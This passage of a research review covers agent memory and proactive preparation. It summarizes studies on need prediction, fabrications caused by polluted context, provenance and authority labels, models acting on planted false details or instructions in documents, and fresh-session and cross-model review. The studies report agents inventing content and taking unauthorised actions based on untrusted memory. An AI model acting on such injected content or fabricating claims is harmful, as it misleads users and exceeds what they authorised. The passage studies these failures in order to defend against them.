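Hu and colleagues built ProAct, an agent that prepares for a user's next requests and keeps its guesses about the user separate from the facts it collects. Between messages, a model predicts up to three things the user may soon need. For each, it records the need, the reason for expecting it, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a plan for finding the information. ProAct drops predictions with a confidence below 0.6.

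It then scores the remaining candidates from 0 to 100 on relevance to the user (r), the gap in what the agent knows (g), the value the result would add to existing memory (v) and timeliness (t). The overall score is the average:

S = 0.25r + 0.25g + 0.25v + 0.25t

ProAct researches a candidate straight away only if S is at least 60.

In the paper's example, a user has just asked the agent to schedule a project review for 10 o'clock the next morning. The agent predicts that the user will want slides, and gives this need scores of 95, 80, 90 and 95. The total is 360, so S is 90. The other candidates score lower:

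| Predicted need | Confidence | r | g | v | t | S | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides for the review | 0.90 | 95 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 90 | Research now |
| Summary of project risks | 0.82 | 90 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 83 | Research now if time remains |
| Agenda and checklist | 0.72 | 70 | 35 | 40 | 70 | 54 | Queue |
| Definitions of project metrics | 0.70 | 55 | 70 | 45 | 50 | 55 | Store only |

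For the slides, ProAct checks its memory for progress notes, risks and milestones, and searches only for what is missing. It writes an outline and stores it with its provenance (links to the evidence behind it). A final score determines whether ProAct interrupts the user with the outline, saves it for a later reply or stores it silently.

Confidence matters only at the first filter. A need with a confidence of 0.6 and a score of 90 gets researched, while one with a confidence of 0.95 and a score of 59 does not, even though the second has the higher product of confidence and score (56 versus 54). None of the four scores measures whether the finished note will be true, which depends on the retrieval step.

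The separation would have helped with the user who asked about trams in Porto. ProAct could predict that the user would want tram times and look them up. If the guess were wrong, memory would contain true but useless information about trams, instead of the statement "The user is travelling to Porto."

### Results on 200 scenarios

Hu and colleagues tested ProAct on 200 invented scenarios, each with a fact sheet and an ordered list of what the user needs to know. A model played the user and skipped any item the assistant had already covered. Another model compared the assistant's replies with the fact sheet.

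| | No idle-time work | Undirected idle-time work | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns to cover all essential needs | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Share of claims that were unsupported | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Needs covered by the end | 89.2% | 90.5% | 95.6% |
| Extra tokens per scenario | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

ProAct needed 14.8% fewer turns than the purely reactive agent, and its hallucination rate was 28.1% lower. The undirected version, which did background research without first predicting needs, saved less than 1% of turns, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing what to research.

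The hallucination rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinated, so it can fall just because an agent states more true facts. ProAct would have had to make about 39% more claims for this to explain the whole drop. That seems unlikely, since it covered only 7% more of the users' needs, but extra true claims may explain part of the drop.

Preparation also made some conversations worse. In six scenarios, ProAct covered fewer of the essential needs than the reactive agent. In one of these, about which museum objects to conserve first, the reactive agent covered all 14 needs and ProAct covered seven, even though it had anticipated 30% of the predictable ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prepared material took up room in the replies that was needed to answer the user's questions. ProAct anticipated at least one need in 192 scenarios, but in 82 of them the user still had to ask at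 least as many questions as before.

### Why ProAct gained where other agents lost

ProAct could look up what it needed on the fact sheet, while the worker in the boxing run was still waiting for a search result. This may be why these results differ from those of *IdleSpec*, in which sleep-time notes lowered the accuracy of one small model and hardly changed that of two others.

The scenarios also favour prediction, because Hu and colleagues built predictable follow-up questions into them and checked that there were enough to give a proactive agent something to do. Real users change the subject more freely. The main measure gives ProAct credit for volunteering a fact early, whereas *IdleSpec* counted only correct final answers.

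No version of ProAct in the main comparison left out retrieval or provenance, so the experiment can't show how much either contributed. The assistant also used GPT-4o models, which are now old.

Supporting each statement with evidence does not stop an agent from answering a different question from the one the user asked. In the World Cup run, the worker could have attached a reliable source to every statement about Chelsea and still concluded "England". ProAct's record of the predicted need could help, because a program could compare it with the user's actual question. Hu and colleagues did not test this comparison.

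### Four fabrications in a working agent

A worker can also go wrong because the software gives it bad material. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, examined eight weeks of failures in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. It does about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results over messaging apps. Of 22 failures that at first raised no useful alarm, four put invented content in front of the user:

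- A platform crisis: a malformed character made requests fail during a nightly job, and a script saved the error messages as if they were summaries of the user's notes. A model looking for themes in them wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a site that hosts AI models.
- A repair: the software saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary assistant message. When the user asked about something else 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for changing the computer's disk permissions.
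- A weekly review: after a model call failed, a backup script sent leftover headings as the review and recorded that a model had written it.
- A software release: a model read a list of research papers related to the user's project, concluded that the project must have shipped, and announced a release that had not happened.

Wu attributes all four cases to polluted context, not to a fault in the model. This explanation fits the first two best. In the third, a script produced the false content without a model. In the fourth, the papers were real, but the model had no information about why they were in its prompt.

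The remedies were mostly ordinary software fixes. Error messages now go to a separate channel, which alone would have prevented the imaginary crisis. The software also removes alerts from the chat before a model reads it, and labels each source's credibility on a five-level scale. The last safeguard is a set of instructions not to invent things, which includes exact phrases from past fabrications that the model must not use.

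In one job, the patterns Wu targeted, such as long causal chains and "therefore"-type claims, became 53% to 92% less common. This doesn't show how many false statements remained, because a model can make the same claim in different words. Wu and an AI assistant that had helped build the system classified the failures, and no one independently checked their classifications. About 70% of the failures were discovered because a person noticed something odd in the output, so the study may have missed more convincing fabrications.

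A filter for error messages would not have stopped the note about Fury and Bivol, which looked like a normal finding.

### Recording where a statement came from

A label could have marked that note as a guess. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how agents record evidence, recommends storing each memory with its source type, time, author, supporting evidence and confidence, along with a history of changes (*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026)). It also recommends keeping raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised memories apart. Part of the boxing note might then have looked like this:

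| Statement | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tyson first lost on February 11, 1990 | Extracted fact | Search result |
| Fury first lost on March 24, 2023 | Inference | None |
| Fury was 34 at his first defeat | Inference | The line above, and his birth date |

An executor with this table could see which date to look up, and that Fury's age depends on it.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, built this kind of separation into the memory itself. Their system stores exact passages, search cues and factual claims as different types of record. Only claims can serve as facts, and every claim must link to at least one passage. On 400 questions about long conversations, the system scored 48.3 on average, compared with 40.7 for the next best memory system. On questions that the agent should have declined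 to answer, it scored 37.5, compared with 25.0 for the next best. However, a model writes the claims, and the rule requires only that a link exists, so a claim can still go beyond the passage it cites.

Labels also have to survive later rewriting. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that merged similar notes and rebuilt their labels from a fixed list of fields. It silently dropped every other field, including the number of past cases that supported a note. The developers now run an automatic test that checks that this information is kept.

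### Claims that lose their limits

A rewrite can keep a claim but drop the limits on how an agent may use it. An agent may update a user's profile if the user says "I live in Seattle", but it should ask the user first if it read that claim in someone else's report. Consolidation can turn both into "The user lives in Seattle."

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories that differed only in the source of a claim, then tested seven methods of writing memories, each with seven models. Collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of method and model, and the remaining one stored none of the claims from unauthorised sources.

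On average, the models left out 74.0% of those claims, kept 8.2% with their limits and kept 17.8% without them. So about two-thirds of the claims that got into memory had lost their limits.

The researchers then gave models a stored claim and a task that depended on it:

| What the memory contained | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
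| The claim, with its source in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When models were given only the claim, they acted about equally often whether or not they had permission. Naming the source in the sentence helped a little, and a separate label helped far more.

Those labels were correct by design, but a model can also assign them. In a test of the whole process, labels predicted by a model cut unauthorised actions from 59 out of 350 to none. The number of authorised tasks completed went from 139 to 140. It stayed low partly because many of the necessary claims had never reached memory, and labelling can't restore them.

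These labels show whether a source can authorise an action. Under the benchmark's rules, a user's statement can do so but a tool's result cannot. Prepared notes would need a different scale, one that ranks sources by how likely they are to be correct. For a fact such as Fury's boxing record, a search result should usually count for more than the user's recollection, and both should count for more than a worker's guess.

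### When models ignore the labels

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested whether current models follow labels that nothing enforces. Six models did simulated office work over 60 sessions and read documents that contained planted false details or instructions. Showing the models where each memory came from cut the share of planted items that led to a wrong action. The share fell to 1% or less for four models, but GPT-6.1 Terra still acted on 15% of the items and Llama 4 Maverick on 67%.

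When a trusted and an untrusted entry were both available and a model used one, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. The failures came when only untrusted entries were available. When asked to take an action in that situation, Llama used them in 347 of 349 cases, while Gemini 3.8 Flash never did. A prepared note is often the only entry on its subject, so an executor like Llama would probably use it regardless of its label.

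A program can enforce the labels by blocking an action based on an untrusted memory until the user approves the action. This stopped every planted item for five of the models. With Llama, 5% of them still got through, because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten.

With enforcement, the models completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, even when no false memories were planted. Without the defence, they completed 89% to 100%. For some models, the drop was larger in the version that only showed labels. When the software merged a user's statement with an untrusted one, it gave the result the lower label, and the agent then asked for details the user had already given.

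Older models were less consistent. In Kwon's access-control test, the tag "unverified" cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong approvals from 77% to 18%, but had no effect on GPT-4o mini. An instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but only because the models passed every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

Keeping the user's doubt in the wording of the memory worked better. Kwon told the memory-writing model to preserve the user's own uncertainty, and wrong approvals fell from 45% to 10%. The model still recorded confident statements as confident, so the agent could act on them.

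### Review in a fresh session

A model could also check the notes before the executor reads them. Many models are worse at correcting errors in their own part of a conversation, so a new session might review the notes better than the session that wrote them.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions:

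| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the finished work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, twice | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

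Precision is the share of reported errors that matched planted ones, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two.

Only the difference between the fresh session and the repeated review is statistically reliable (p = 0.004). The fresh session ranked first in just one of three rounds. An earlier version of the paper claimed a wider advantage, but Song narrowed the claim after finding that the records for one same-session round might not be real model output. Language may also have affected the scores, because the fresh-session reviews were in English and the original-session reviews were in Korean.

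A developer who wants a second review therefore has some reason to open a new session for it, but the study doesn't show that a fresh review is better than a single ordinary one. Every method missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

Besides the finished text, a reviewer of prepared notes would need the original question to catch the error in the World Cup note, and the earlier search results to catch Tyson's altered birth date. In Song's test, the reviewer that saw the original request did worse than the one that didn't, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

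Reviewers also need search to catch some errors. When a fresh session reviewed a draft of Song's own paper, it found 15 errors but missed that seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. Another session, focused on checking references, found these. A reviewer without search could just as easily accept the claim that Bivol defeated Fury.

### Using a different model as the reviewer

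A fresh session of the same model has the same training, so it may get the same facts wrong as the session that wrote the text. A follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), compared reviewer models from different companies on the same 30 pieces. Two fresh Claude sessions shared 52% of their findings, while a Claude session and a session of another company's model shared 37% to 46%.

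One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap outside reviewer, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in the same session. The outside models also raised false alarms, sometimes reporting that real features or tools did not exist. A system that applied such corrections automatically could replace a true statement in the notes with a false one.

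Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports two models with no publicly stated connection that gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong. If two strong models accept a date in a note, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers, so a developer would do better to have one of the models look up the date.
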